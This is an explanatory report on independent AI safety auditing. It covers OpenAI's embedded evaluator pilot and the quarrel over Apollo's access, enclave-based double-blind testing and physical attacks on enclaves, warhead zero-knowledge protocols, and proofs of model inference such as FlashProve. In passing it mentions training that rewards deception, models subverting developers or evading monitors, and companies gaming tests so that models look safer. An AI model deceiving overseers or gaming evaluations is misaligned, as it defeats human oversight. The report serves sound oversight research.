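If Apollo found that a training run had rewarded deception, OpenAI could not delete the finding for being embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to delete the reward settings and sample rollouts that proved it, since those would show a rival how OpenAI trains its models. Readers would then see a serious accusation with little evidence, which is easier for a company to dismiss. If OpenAI's real motive were to avoid embarrassment, that would be hard to prove, because protecting trade secrets would be a legitimate reason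 for the same request.

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". That phrase could cover almost everything an embedded assessor learns.

An earlier case shows how broadly a company can define confidential information. In October 2025, METR published a review of how OpenAI had studied the risks of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download (METR 2025). METR had recommended that OpenAI give clearer criteria for its danger thresholds. To show how the company had followed up, METR originally cited differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it regards the contents of unpublished drafts as confidential. METR complied and reported that its conclusions had not changed. The comparison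 seems unlikely to have helped a rival, but it would have helped readers judge how OpenAI responds to criticism.

A stricter rule covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one, but may publish results only about released models. The rule keeps competitors from learning what OpenAI's next model can do and when it might be released. It also keeps the public from learning about any problems in the unreleased models that Apollo and others worry about most. OpenAI evidently doesn't consider every fact about internal use too sensitive to publish, since Apollo plans to cover internal deployment in its second public report. Transluce could have asked for a delay instead of a ban, so that it could publish its findings on an internal model when OpenAI released the model.

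### The right to describe the gaps

Under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, an inspector who was refused a file might not be free to tell anyone, because the request would reveal that the file exists and the refusal itself would be confidential. The contract therefore has to provide for meta-transparency. Apollo Research calls OpenAI's agreement to it an essential part of the pilot.

Apollo can describe the conditions and limits of its work, including questions it could not assess. It can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. Transluce can list its requests for access and the answers, and disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will record its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can compare them with those of other assessments.

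These rights don't reveal OpenAI's trade secrets, as long as the assessor describes a gap in general terms. A statement such as "OpenAI declined to show us the grading code for one family of tasks" contains nothing a rival could use. But the rights don't give the assessor the missing information. They work through embarrassment, so they depend on someone noticing the statement and on the company caring.

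The last part of the protocol sets responsible disclosure periods, which are delays between reporting a problem to the company and making it public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already asked for this in September, when it included time to fix findings before publication among its seven principles for outside assessors. If the finding is a safeguard flaw that criminals could exploit, the delay protects the public as well as the company.

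Delaying publication makes less sense for a finding that no outsider could exploit, such as a reward for deception in a finished training run. For such findings, a contract should allow only enough time to correct errors. The contract should set an end date for the delay even when the finding is a real vulnerability. Software researchers commonly give a company 90 days and then publish whether or not it has fixed the flaw, because a company that can extend the delay has less reason to hurry.

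### Whether this meets Altman's pledge

In September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same "employee-like access" as Anthropic. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called the September promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to NPR.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access", including to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and left out Altman's pledge. The accord asks for an independent outside assessor, which is easier to provide than what Altman pledged.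 Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme, because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

On any ordinary reading of Altman's pledge, OpenAI has not met it. An employee can talk to her colleagues without getting each name approved first, and she can read the company's messages. The terms that Anthropic gave METR in October come much closer to that level of access. Altman promised more than a pilot, though a pilot is a reasonable way to start and OpenAI may fulfill the pledge later.

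In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media about the pilot, saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In September, Apollo had argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access as an employee has.

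OpenAI rejected the complaint. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, who called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going". Nightingale sided with Apollo, arguing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment. The memo is not wholly independent support, since Nightingale's founder had criticised the programme from the beginning.

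The two statements may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI had planned Apollo's work in two stages, and Chen's word "initial" suggests that he was describing the start of it, while Meinke was describing the whole. But if Meinke is right, Apollo can't do the job it announced. It set out to check four claims, only one of which is about whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers. Examining one part of one model's training would not settle even that claim, and it would reveal very little about what models did during internal use or whether OpenAI's monitors would have caught them.

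The announcement made this quarrel possible because OpenAI promised Apollo "selected" models and "relevant" training data without saying who would select the models or judge which data was relevant. A safer contract would list the models, stages of training and systems, with a date for each, in a schedule that both sides sign before the team arrives. The parties could keep the list confidential and publish only how many items OpenAI had delivered on time. As of 5 December, OpenAI and Apollo were still negotiating.

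## Secure enclaves for testing hidden models

OpenAI and Apollo were arguing over how much an evaluator may see, but for some tests the evaluator doesn't need to see any of the company's secrets. For example, to measure how often a model gives harmful answers to 500 prompts, someone has to run the model on the evaluator's prompts, but neither side has to see what the other provides. They can run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs code on data the machine's operator cannot read.

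Without an enclave, one side usually has to put its secret at risk (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Test questions often end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong signs of this leakage in about half of 31 models.

### How an enclave test works

The two sides first agree on a program that will ask the model the questions and record or grade the answers. Both read its code to check that it won't copy the questions into its output or send the weights over the internet. They can write the program without seeing each other's secrets by using a mock model and mock questions, which have the same format as the real ones but made-up contents.

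One side then supplies or rents a machine and starts the enclave. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the test program, the machine computes a hash of that layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The processor then signs the list of hashes with a secret key derived from numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip, producing a signed statement called a remote attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

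Each side checks the attestation independently. It compares the hashes with those of the software it approved and looks for a random number it has just sent, which shows that the attestation is new. If any hash is wrong, neither side sends its data. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Anyone can encrypt data with this key, but only that enclave can decrypt it. The company encrypts its weights, encrypts their decryption key with the enclave's public key, and sends both. The evaluator does the same with its questions.

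Inside the enclave, the software decrypts the weights and the questions and runs the test. The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, so an operator who reads the memory sees only scrambled data. A large model also needs graphics chips, which do most of the calculation. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip to support enclaves. It provides its own attestation, shields its memory from the rest of the machine, and exchanges only encrypted data with the processor.

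When the test ends, the enclave releases only the agreed output, such as the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful answer. It then shuts down, and its temporary keys disappear.

This procedure assumes that both sides can read all the code, but the software that runs a commercial model is often secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if an automatic check confirms that those parts use only approved basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code can't leak the questions. It could still change the score, because a company could use the same operations to build a filter that makes its model look safer during the test.

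### Who must still be trusted

Both sides have to trust Intel or AMD, which make the processor, and Nvidia, which makes the graphics chip. If a chip maker's signing keys leaked, anyone who had them could forge an attestation. The lowest layers of the chip makers' software are also secret, so outsiders can't check them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

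The source code for the higher software layers can be public. If anyone can rebuild those layers from it and get the same hash, one honest checker is enough to expose a substituted program. An attestation shows only that the approved program is running, so each side still depends on reviewers to catch flaws in the code before approving it.

The side that provides the machine can also switch it off. Doing so reveals no secrets, but a company that expected a bad score could stop the test and blame a technical fault. The contract should therefore require the evaluator's report to list every test that started but did not finish.

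### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with Anthropic and UK AISI, using public stand-ins for the real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, and UK AISI supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions. The test ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

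The two organisations wrote, approved and ran a joint test, and only the researcher who had started it received the results. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent about 96% of the time writing and approving the test. Beforehand, staff had to set up servers and change firewall rules by hand. The participants wanted something simpler, like the padlock icon that shows web users a connection is secure.

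In the pilot, the evaluator could see the model's design. This did no harm with GPT-2, but a company would not accept it for an unreleased model.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such tests in which each side kept material secret from the other. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI tested it with prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

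Trask and colleagues disclose several ways the tests fell short of the full design. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's software for running Gemini, because it contained proprietary code and rewriting it from open parts would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not reproduce parts of the operating system exactly, because building them requires private signing keys. Finally, Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

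Google therefore owned the model, ran the data centre and vouched for the enclave. Its staff would have had to attack their own company's system to read the prompts. That is unlikely, but an evaluator who distrusted Google would have had little reason to be reassured. The enclave was better protection against accidents. On an ordinary server, prompts can end up in a log that another team later uses for training, without anyone acting in bad faith.

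AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them by hand, so in this case the full answers left the enclave, and AVERI had to guard any dangerous ones about weapons. Google could not see which prompts had made its model fail. An evaluator who uses this method should therefore describe serious failures to the company separately, without revealing the exact questions, so that the company can fix them.

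Trask and colleagues published the method but no safety scores for Gemini. Their tests are evidence that two organisations can agree to use an enclave for real secrets. The team reports that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing costs. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind.

### Checking that users get the tested model

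A company could put a well-behaved model in the enclave and sell a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, describes a three-stage system that addresses this.

In an optional preparation stage, an enclave compresses the model to fit on a smaller machine and signs a record that the compressed copy came from the original. In the audit stage, another enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result. It signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log. In the last stage, the company serves its customers from an enclave that compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer includes an attestation that it came from a model with that audit result.

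Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used Amazon's enclaves, which worked only on ordinary processors. The prototype was slow and expensive.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
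| Graphics chip, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

A test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about three days in the enclave and 41 minutes on the graphics chip. Almost all of this difference came from running without a graphics chip, since the enclave itself reduced the speed by only about 10%. The enclave also doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine.

The compressed model correctly answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test, while the full version on the graphics chip answered 58.9%. Other differences in the set-up caused some of the gap. But a signed record that one model was made from another doesn't prove that they behave alike, so a safety test should use the version that customers get.

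The customer stage requires the company to run its whole service in enclaves. This is more plausible than it was in 2025, because Google Cloud now uses enclaves on Intel and Nvidia chips to run part of Apple's private AI service. But AI companies update their models often, and each update changes the hash and needs a new audit. The hash also has to cover the instructions and filters around the model, which can change its behaviour as much as new weights would. Models used only inside the company are even harder to verify, because there are no outside customers to check the attestations.

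If a company won't serve its model from enclaves, an evaluator could buy ordinary access and compare the model's answers with those from the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions methods for using a model's answers to detect a change in its weights, but says researchers need to understand the methods' limits better. An embedded evaluator could more simply compare the hash of the tested file with the hashes of the files on the company's servers.

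### Speed on current chips

*Frontier AI Auditing* concluded in January 2026 that enclave tests would have to become much more efficient to be practical for frontier models. Measurements from later that year suggest that speed is no longer the main problem for a model that fits on one machine.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with and without enclave protection on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. For a model with 229 billion parameters, protection reduced output by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight. With standard software not adapted for enclaves, the reduction was 30 to 40%, mostly because such software sends many instructions to the graphics chip, and each takes longer to send through an encrypted channel. Protection slowed training by 10 to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company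 that specialises in this technology, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. They did not test whether the protection was secure.

Other 2026 research reports similar results. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a delay on the older H100 that users would notice, and warns against assuming that one figure applies to every model.

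The largest models need several machines linked together, and none of these measurements covers that. Trask and colleagues name it as their next step.

### What the output can give away

Encrypting the weights and the questions achieves little if the output reveals them. The size of the output limits how much can escape. A pass or fail result carries one bit of information, and a score out of 500 carries about nine. Ten thousand full answers of 2,000 characters each come to about 20 megabytes, whereas the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model fill about 16 gigabytes. Full answers could therefore hold at most about 0.1% of the weights, but they could easily contain a short secret, such as a detail of the model's design. A rival could also use the answers to train its own model.

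Repeated tests can reveal more than a single test does. For example, a company could load a doctored model that refuses every request except those about one pathogen. The number of harmful answers would reveal roughly how many questions in the evaluator's secret test concern that pathogen, and the company could repeat this for other subjects to learn what the test covers. The simplest defence is to limit the number of runs and require the company to register each model's hash in advance.

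The parties can also round the score or have the program add random noise to it. In a test of 500 questions, one question changes the score by 0.2 percentage points, so a random error of about two points would hide it. But someone who ran the test 100 times and averaged the scores would reduce the error to about 0.2 points, so noise works only with a limit on runs. Noise also makes rare failures harder to measure. In the Cambridge prototype, the model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases, and an error of two points would have made that figure almost useless. For rare but serious failures, the parties would do better to report the exact score and allow very few runs.

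Information can also leak while the test is running, because the operator may be able to see how long each step takes and which parts of memory the program uses. Nvidia switches off its detailed timing tools in protected mode for this reason, according to Asad and Grunseid. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security notice from April, addresses a report by researchers that a malicious cloud operator could infer sensitive data from Intel's enclaves in this way. Intel replied that programmers can prevent this by following its guidelines. Code review is therefore harder, because reviewers have to look for revealing patterns in timing and memory use as well as for outright theft.

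### When an evaluator notices something unexpected

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model refuses dangerous chemistry questions in English but hesitates oddly in French. If the approved program accepts any prompt, she can run it again with more French questions, within the agreed limit. To examine the model's activations, or rewrite its reasoning partway through as researchers did with OpenAI's o3, she needs new code, which both sides must review before the enclave will run it.

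The company and the evaluator could approve a set of tools in advance, including some for reading activations. That would save time, but more flexible tools also give the evaluator more ways to extract information about the model, so the company would probably want to check their output. At some point it would be simpler to let the evaluator work on the company's premises. Enclaves suit tests whose questions the evaluator can decide on beforehand, and much of what embedded evaluators do, such as interviewing staff or working out the cause of an incident, is not that kind of test.

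### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that let someone with physical access to a machine learn secrets that its enclave should protect. The attacker does this by fitting a small device between the memory and the rest of the computer. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost less than $50 for one attack, Battering RAM, and about $1,000 for another, WireTap. Both worked on an older type of memory.

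The third attack also works on newer machines. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their device from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They extracted an Intel processor's attestation key, which let them sign false attestations that looked genuine. They could also pass Nvidia's check while running a program with no protection. AMD's newest enclaves were also vulnerable.

The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that its enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't repair current chips. The manufacturers' view is reasonable for a bank that rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers.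 But Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that an attacker with physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to stop.

In AI inspections, an enclave's security depends heavily on who owns the building that houses it. A company that tests its model on its own machine has unlimited physical access, skilled engineers and no one watching. It could read the evaluator's questions, or test a different model and sign a false record of the result. An attestation from such a machine is therefore little more trustworthy than the company's word. If the evaluator owns the machine, the company's weights are at risk instead.

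The obvious remedy is to put the machine in a data centre that belongs to neither side. An ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is, so *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a signature from the data centre's operator. A company could then no longer pass off a tampered machine in its own basement as one in a guarded data centre. The signature would not have helped in the Gemini tests, where Google itself was the operator. Neutral cloud providers are also scarce, since Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

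If the machine has to stay at the company, inspectors could examine it before the test, seal the case and stay with it until the test ends. They would need to trust that nobody had extracted its key earlier, so a new machine bought by the evaluator would be safest.

Newer designs do not solve this problem. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving properties of large models with Intel and Nvidia enclaves, explicitly excludes physical attacks from its threat model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves on AI chips need more research before regulators can rely on them. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are far slower than enclaves for large models.

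### Two simpler options

A company and an evaluator can often test a model without an enclave. They can run the test on the company's ordinary servers, under a contract that forbids the company from recording the questions or training on them. Or they can give the model and the questions to a neutral third party, which runs the test on its own machines.

| | Company's servers under contract | Third party's machines | Enclave |
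|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the questions | The company | The third party | Someone who attacks the machine |
| Who could copy the weights | Nobody new | The third party, or a thief who breaks in | Someone who attacks the machine |
| What shows which model was tested | The company's word | The third party's checks | The attestation |
| Following up a surprise | Easy, if the company agrees | Easy, if the third party has the skill | Slow if it needs new code |

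The contract is the cheapest option and keeps the weights where they are. Isaac and colleagues acknowledge that contracts and no-log servers have long protected outside evaluators' prompts. But the evaluator can't easily detect a breach, because a model that has trained on the questions simply scores better. An embedded evaluator could reduce this risk by checking the logging settings before and after the test. The evaluator should also keep a fresh set of questions for the next model.

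A third party can inspect everything, so it can investigate unexpected results and check that the company supplied the right files. But it would hold the weights of a valuable model, perhaps of several competing ones, and would need security as good as the labs' own, which few organisations have. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI, one of the best-equipped candidates, described recent improvements to the security of its tests and said that work remained. A government facility can meet the standard, as in the classified nuclear tests of Claude, but a company may not want to give a government its weights for every routine test.

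For most tests today, a contract and a fresh set of questions are probably enough. An enclave is worth the extra work when good questions are expensive to replace or too sensitive for the company to read, and the company will not let its weights leave its control. The two sides should then rent the machine from a cloud provider that has no stake in the company.

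## Zero-knowledge proofs for warheads and AI models

An enclave protects secrets only if both sides can trust the chip. Arms inspectors have a similar problem with radiation detectors. In 2014, two physicists and a computer scientist proposed a way to inspect nuclear warheads with detectors that contain no electronics. Their method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Cryptographers invented such proofs in the 1980s for statements about numbers, and AI developers have begun to use them to prove which model produced an answer.

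### Information barriers

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle 100 warheads. An inspector has to confirm that each sealed container holds a real warhead, because the country could deliver dummies and keep its weapons. Measuring the radiation would show whether the warhead is real, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the bomb's materials and shape. Managed access is of little use here because the inspector has to measure what the host wants to cover.

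Starting in the 1990s, weapons laboratories tried to solve this with information barriers, which are closed boxes containing a detector and a small computer. The computer compares the detector's measurement with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or with a recording of a known warhead. It then turns on a green light for a match or a red light for a mismatch, and the inspector sees only the light.

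Neither side can trust a box built by the other. The host could hide a switch that turns the light green for a dummy warhead, and the inspector's country could hide a memory chip that stores the measurement. The inspector can't take the box apart after the inspection, because it has measured a warhead and the host won't let it leave. The two sides could build several identical boxes together and dismantle one at random beforehand, but a modern processor has far too many parts for anyone to check them all. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built such a box using a type of processor from 1975 that early Apple computers used. The processor is simple enough to examine, and its designers are very unlikely to have planned to cheat in a warhead inspection decades later.

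In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that information barriers make inspections much more complex and are hard for either side to approve. They wanted a system that never records the secret and so needs much less of a barrier.

### The warhead protocol

Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with buckets. Suppose a host has two closed bags of 30 marbles each and wants to prove that they hold the same number without revealing that number. She secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector chooses which bag goes into which bucket, and the host pours them in. The inspector counts 100 marbles in each bucket, so he knows that the bags held the same number, but not that the number was 30.

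*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) replaces the marbles with neutrons. A beam of fast neutrons passes through the warhead to detectors on the far side. Dense parts of the warhead stop more neutrons, so the counts form a picture, much like an X-ray. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a bubble. The bubbles stay in place, so people can count them without electronics.

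Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with bubbles. Each preload is the complement of the count that a genuine warhead would produce at that position, so together the preloads form a negative of the warhead's image. If the warhead is genuine, the beam adds the missing bubbles, and every detector ends up with the count it would have recorded with no preload and nothing in the beam.

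Glaser (2015) used a total of 5,000 bubbles per detector in simulations. For example, the host would preload an average of 3,800 bubbles in a detector behind a dense part of the warhead, where 1,200 neutrons register on average, and 2,000 in a detector behind a thinner part, where 3,000 register. Both totals come to about 5,000.

The totals vary because neutrons arrive at random. The typical spread of a count is its square root, which is about 71 for 5,000, so roughly two-thirds of the totals from a genuine warhead fall between 4,929 and 5,071. If the host brings a fake that lets 1,500 neutrons through instead of 1,200, the total rises to about 5,300. That excess of 300 is 4.2 times the spread, and a genuine warhead would produce one that large only about once in 90,000 measurements.

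A better fake might let only 1,250 neutrons through. One detector can't reveal this, because an excess of 50 is well within the normal spread. If 100 detectors each had the same excess, their combined total would be 505,000 instead of 500,000. The normal spread of that total is only about 707, so the excess of 5,000 would be seven times the spread.

The preloads have to vary at random too. If the host put exactly 3,800 bubbles in the detector every time, only the 1,200 neutrons would vary, and the totals would have a spread of about 35. An inspector who repeated the measurement could work backwards from this spread to the secret count. If the preload instead varies the way a neutron count does, with an average of 3,800, its spread is about 62. The combined spread is the square root of 3,800 + 1,200, which is again about 71. The average and the spread are then the same behind every part of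 the warhead, so the inspector learns nothing about its design from either.

A dishonest host could preload the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the inspector also measures a reference warhead that he accepts as genuine. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on which object. A host who prepares one set for the real warhead and one for the fake has a 50% chance of escaping detection. That chance falls to 1 in 32 after five rounds, when Glaser puts the inspector's confidence at 95%.

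The inspector still needs a genuine reference. He could pick one himself from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to put dummies on missiles it relies on for its defence.

The protocol also protects the secret only when the two objects match. If an honest host's crew carelessly placed a genuine warhead a few millimetres out of position, the totals would be wrong along its edges and would reveal part of its outline.

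In simulations by Glaser and colleagues, the method distinguished well between intact objects and objects with material removed. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, acknowledged that a practical system still had to be demonstrated. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton tested the idea with real neutrons and preloaded bubble detectors. They used blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads, and the detectors revealed when two arrangements of blocks differed.

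Neutron images are worse at distinguishing between forms of the same element, such as plutonium from a bomb and plutonium from a power reactor. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a method to do this, in which a beam of high-energy photons makes each isotope emit radiation at characteristic energies. A foil of secret composition scrambles the result. In a 2018 experiment, the group distinguished mock warheads containing uranium from fakes containing lead. Neither team tested a real warhead, so the experiments support the physics but don't show that two hostile governments would accept the procedure.

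### Committing to a model

For AI models, unlike warheads, the proof is meant to show an evaluator that an answer came from a particular model, without the company giving her the weights.

The company first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, so that it can't later pass off another model as the original. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint. The company then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically which weights the program used. An enclave also compares fingerprints, but it relies on a chip to confirm which weights were used.

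The evaluator can check the proof with much less work than repeating the whole calculation. A model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. To check the result, the evaluator can multiply the second table by a random column of 10,000 numbers, then multiply the first table by the column this produces. The final column should equal the claimed result multiplied by the random column. The whole check takes only 300 million multiplications. A false result will almost certainly fail, because the company didn't know the random numbers when it produced the result.

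In a real proof, the evaluator doesn't see the tables. The company commits to them and to the intermediate steps, then answers random questions about them. It mixes random numbers into its answers so that they reveal nothing about the weights, much as the preloaded bubbles hide the neutron counts. The company can also generate the questions itself by hashing its commitments, because it can't control the hashes well enough to get easy questions. It can then send the whole proof as a file, without waiting for the evaluator to send questions.

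### From small models to FlashProve

In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues proposed using zero-knowledge proofs for model evaluations. In their design, a company commits to its weights, runs a test, and proves that the committed model produced the score. Later, a customer can ask for a proof that an answer came from the same model. They tried the design mainly on small models, because large ones took too much computing power.

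The same year, Haochen Sun and colleagues built zkLLM, a proof system designed for language models and graphics chips. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it could prove a complete run in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. This was a big advance, but still far slower than running the model. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best proof systems as thousands of times slower than ordinary use, which made them impractical for large models.

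Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with researchers from EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta with 400 billion parameters.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company first spends about 39 minutes preparing a commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests. The evaluator downloads 6.5 megabytes once and then a proof of about 19 megabytes for each request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

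FlashProve is fast partly because it proves only the calculations that Maverick performed, and Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model contains many groups of weights, called experts, and selects among them for each token. FlashProve also proves that the model selected the right experts, without revealing which ones.

*17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese article on the technical report, compares FlashProve with VerInf, an earlier system tested on the same model. The table also includes zkLLM. The hardware differed too much for an exact comparison.

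| System | Model size | Hardware | Time to prove | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One A100 graphics chip | Under 15 minutes | Under 0.2 MB |
| VerInf | 400 billion | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 93,600 MB |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | One H100 graphics chip | 58 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 19 MB |

Checking VerInf's proof also took 17.7 hours, longer than producing it. FlashProve can prove 24 requests together in about 223 seconds, or just over nine seconds each, which is where its headline speed of 110 tokens a second comes from. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a slightly higher speed for batches of 64, but the developers consider batches of that size unreliable on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

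The speed of 110 tokens a second includes both prompt and answer tokens. In the main test, each proof confirmed only that the first token of the answer was the model's top choice. Proving took no longer when the researchers checked every answer token, but the speed was about 39 tokens a second counting only the answers.

Producing a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same requests normally. A company would hardly accept that overhead for every customer, but it matters much less for a safety test. Suppose an evaluator sends 500 prompts, and each prompt and its answer fit within 1,024 tokens. At the published speed, one H100 GPU could prove all the answers in about 78 minutes, for a few dollars. The evaluator would need about 2.4 hours to check the proofs.

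### What stands in the way of using it

The 1,024-token limit is serious because it allows only about 750 words of English for the prompt and answer together. An AI agent working on a long task can easily need a hundred times as much. FlashProve could cover a question about making a toxin, but not the hours of work in which an agent might deceive its supervisors.

FlashProve also works with a modified version of Maverick that calculates in whole numbers. Companies usually run their models with decimal fractions, and rounding can occasionally change which word the model produces. A company that wanted to prove its ordinary answers would have to serve customers the whole-number version or accept that some genuine answers would fail the check.

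A bigger obstacle for commercial models is that FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. This doesn't matter for Maverick, because Meta has published its architecture. Anthropic keeps the architecture of its own models confidential, so it would have to disclose some details to anyone who checked a FlashProve proof, or develop a version that hides them. According to Сизов, neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy the system, and Anthropic describes the work as intermediate progress.

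The proof arrives after the answer, because customers would not wait for it. If hackers had tampered with the model, a customer might act on a harmful answer before the proof exposed the tampering. The delay does little harm in an inspection, because an evaluator can wait. It also lets her collect the answers first and then choose at random which ones the company has to prove. By FlashProve's figures, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7 to 9% to the company's normal computing.

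Someone also has to check the software. The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's main security guarantees. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean and a faster one for normal use, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match. People still have to compare them by hand.

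Google improved a method by which a future quantum computer could break widely used encryption. It published a zero-knowledge proof of the result but kept the method secret, since attackers might use it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how the security firm Trail of Bits produced a proof of an even better result without having a better method. The cryptography worked, but errors in the program that Google used to state its claim allowed a false claim to pass. Google's approach is still a promising way to report hazardous capabilities, because it can establish that a dangerous method exists without teaching anyone to use it.

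### Rival systems and cheaper checks

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another system, from the company Lagrange Labs and several universities, that covers every token a model generates. A third system, Attestable, had a reported speed of 53 tokens a second in August 2026 for a model with 31 billion parameters, on one H100. It handled a text of about 16,000 tokens, far longer than FlashProve allows. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that, as of 12 August, Attestable had not released anything outsiders could use to repeat the test, or disclosed its proof method. The reported speed is therefore little help to an evaluator deciding whether to rely on the system.

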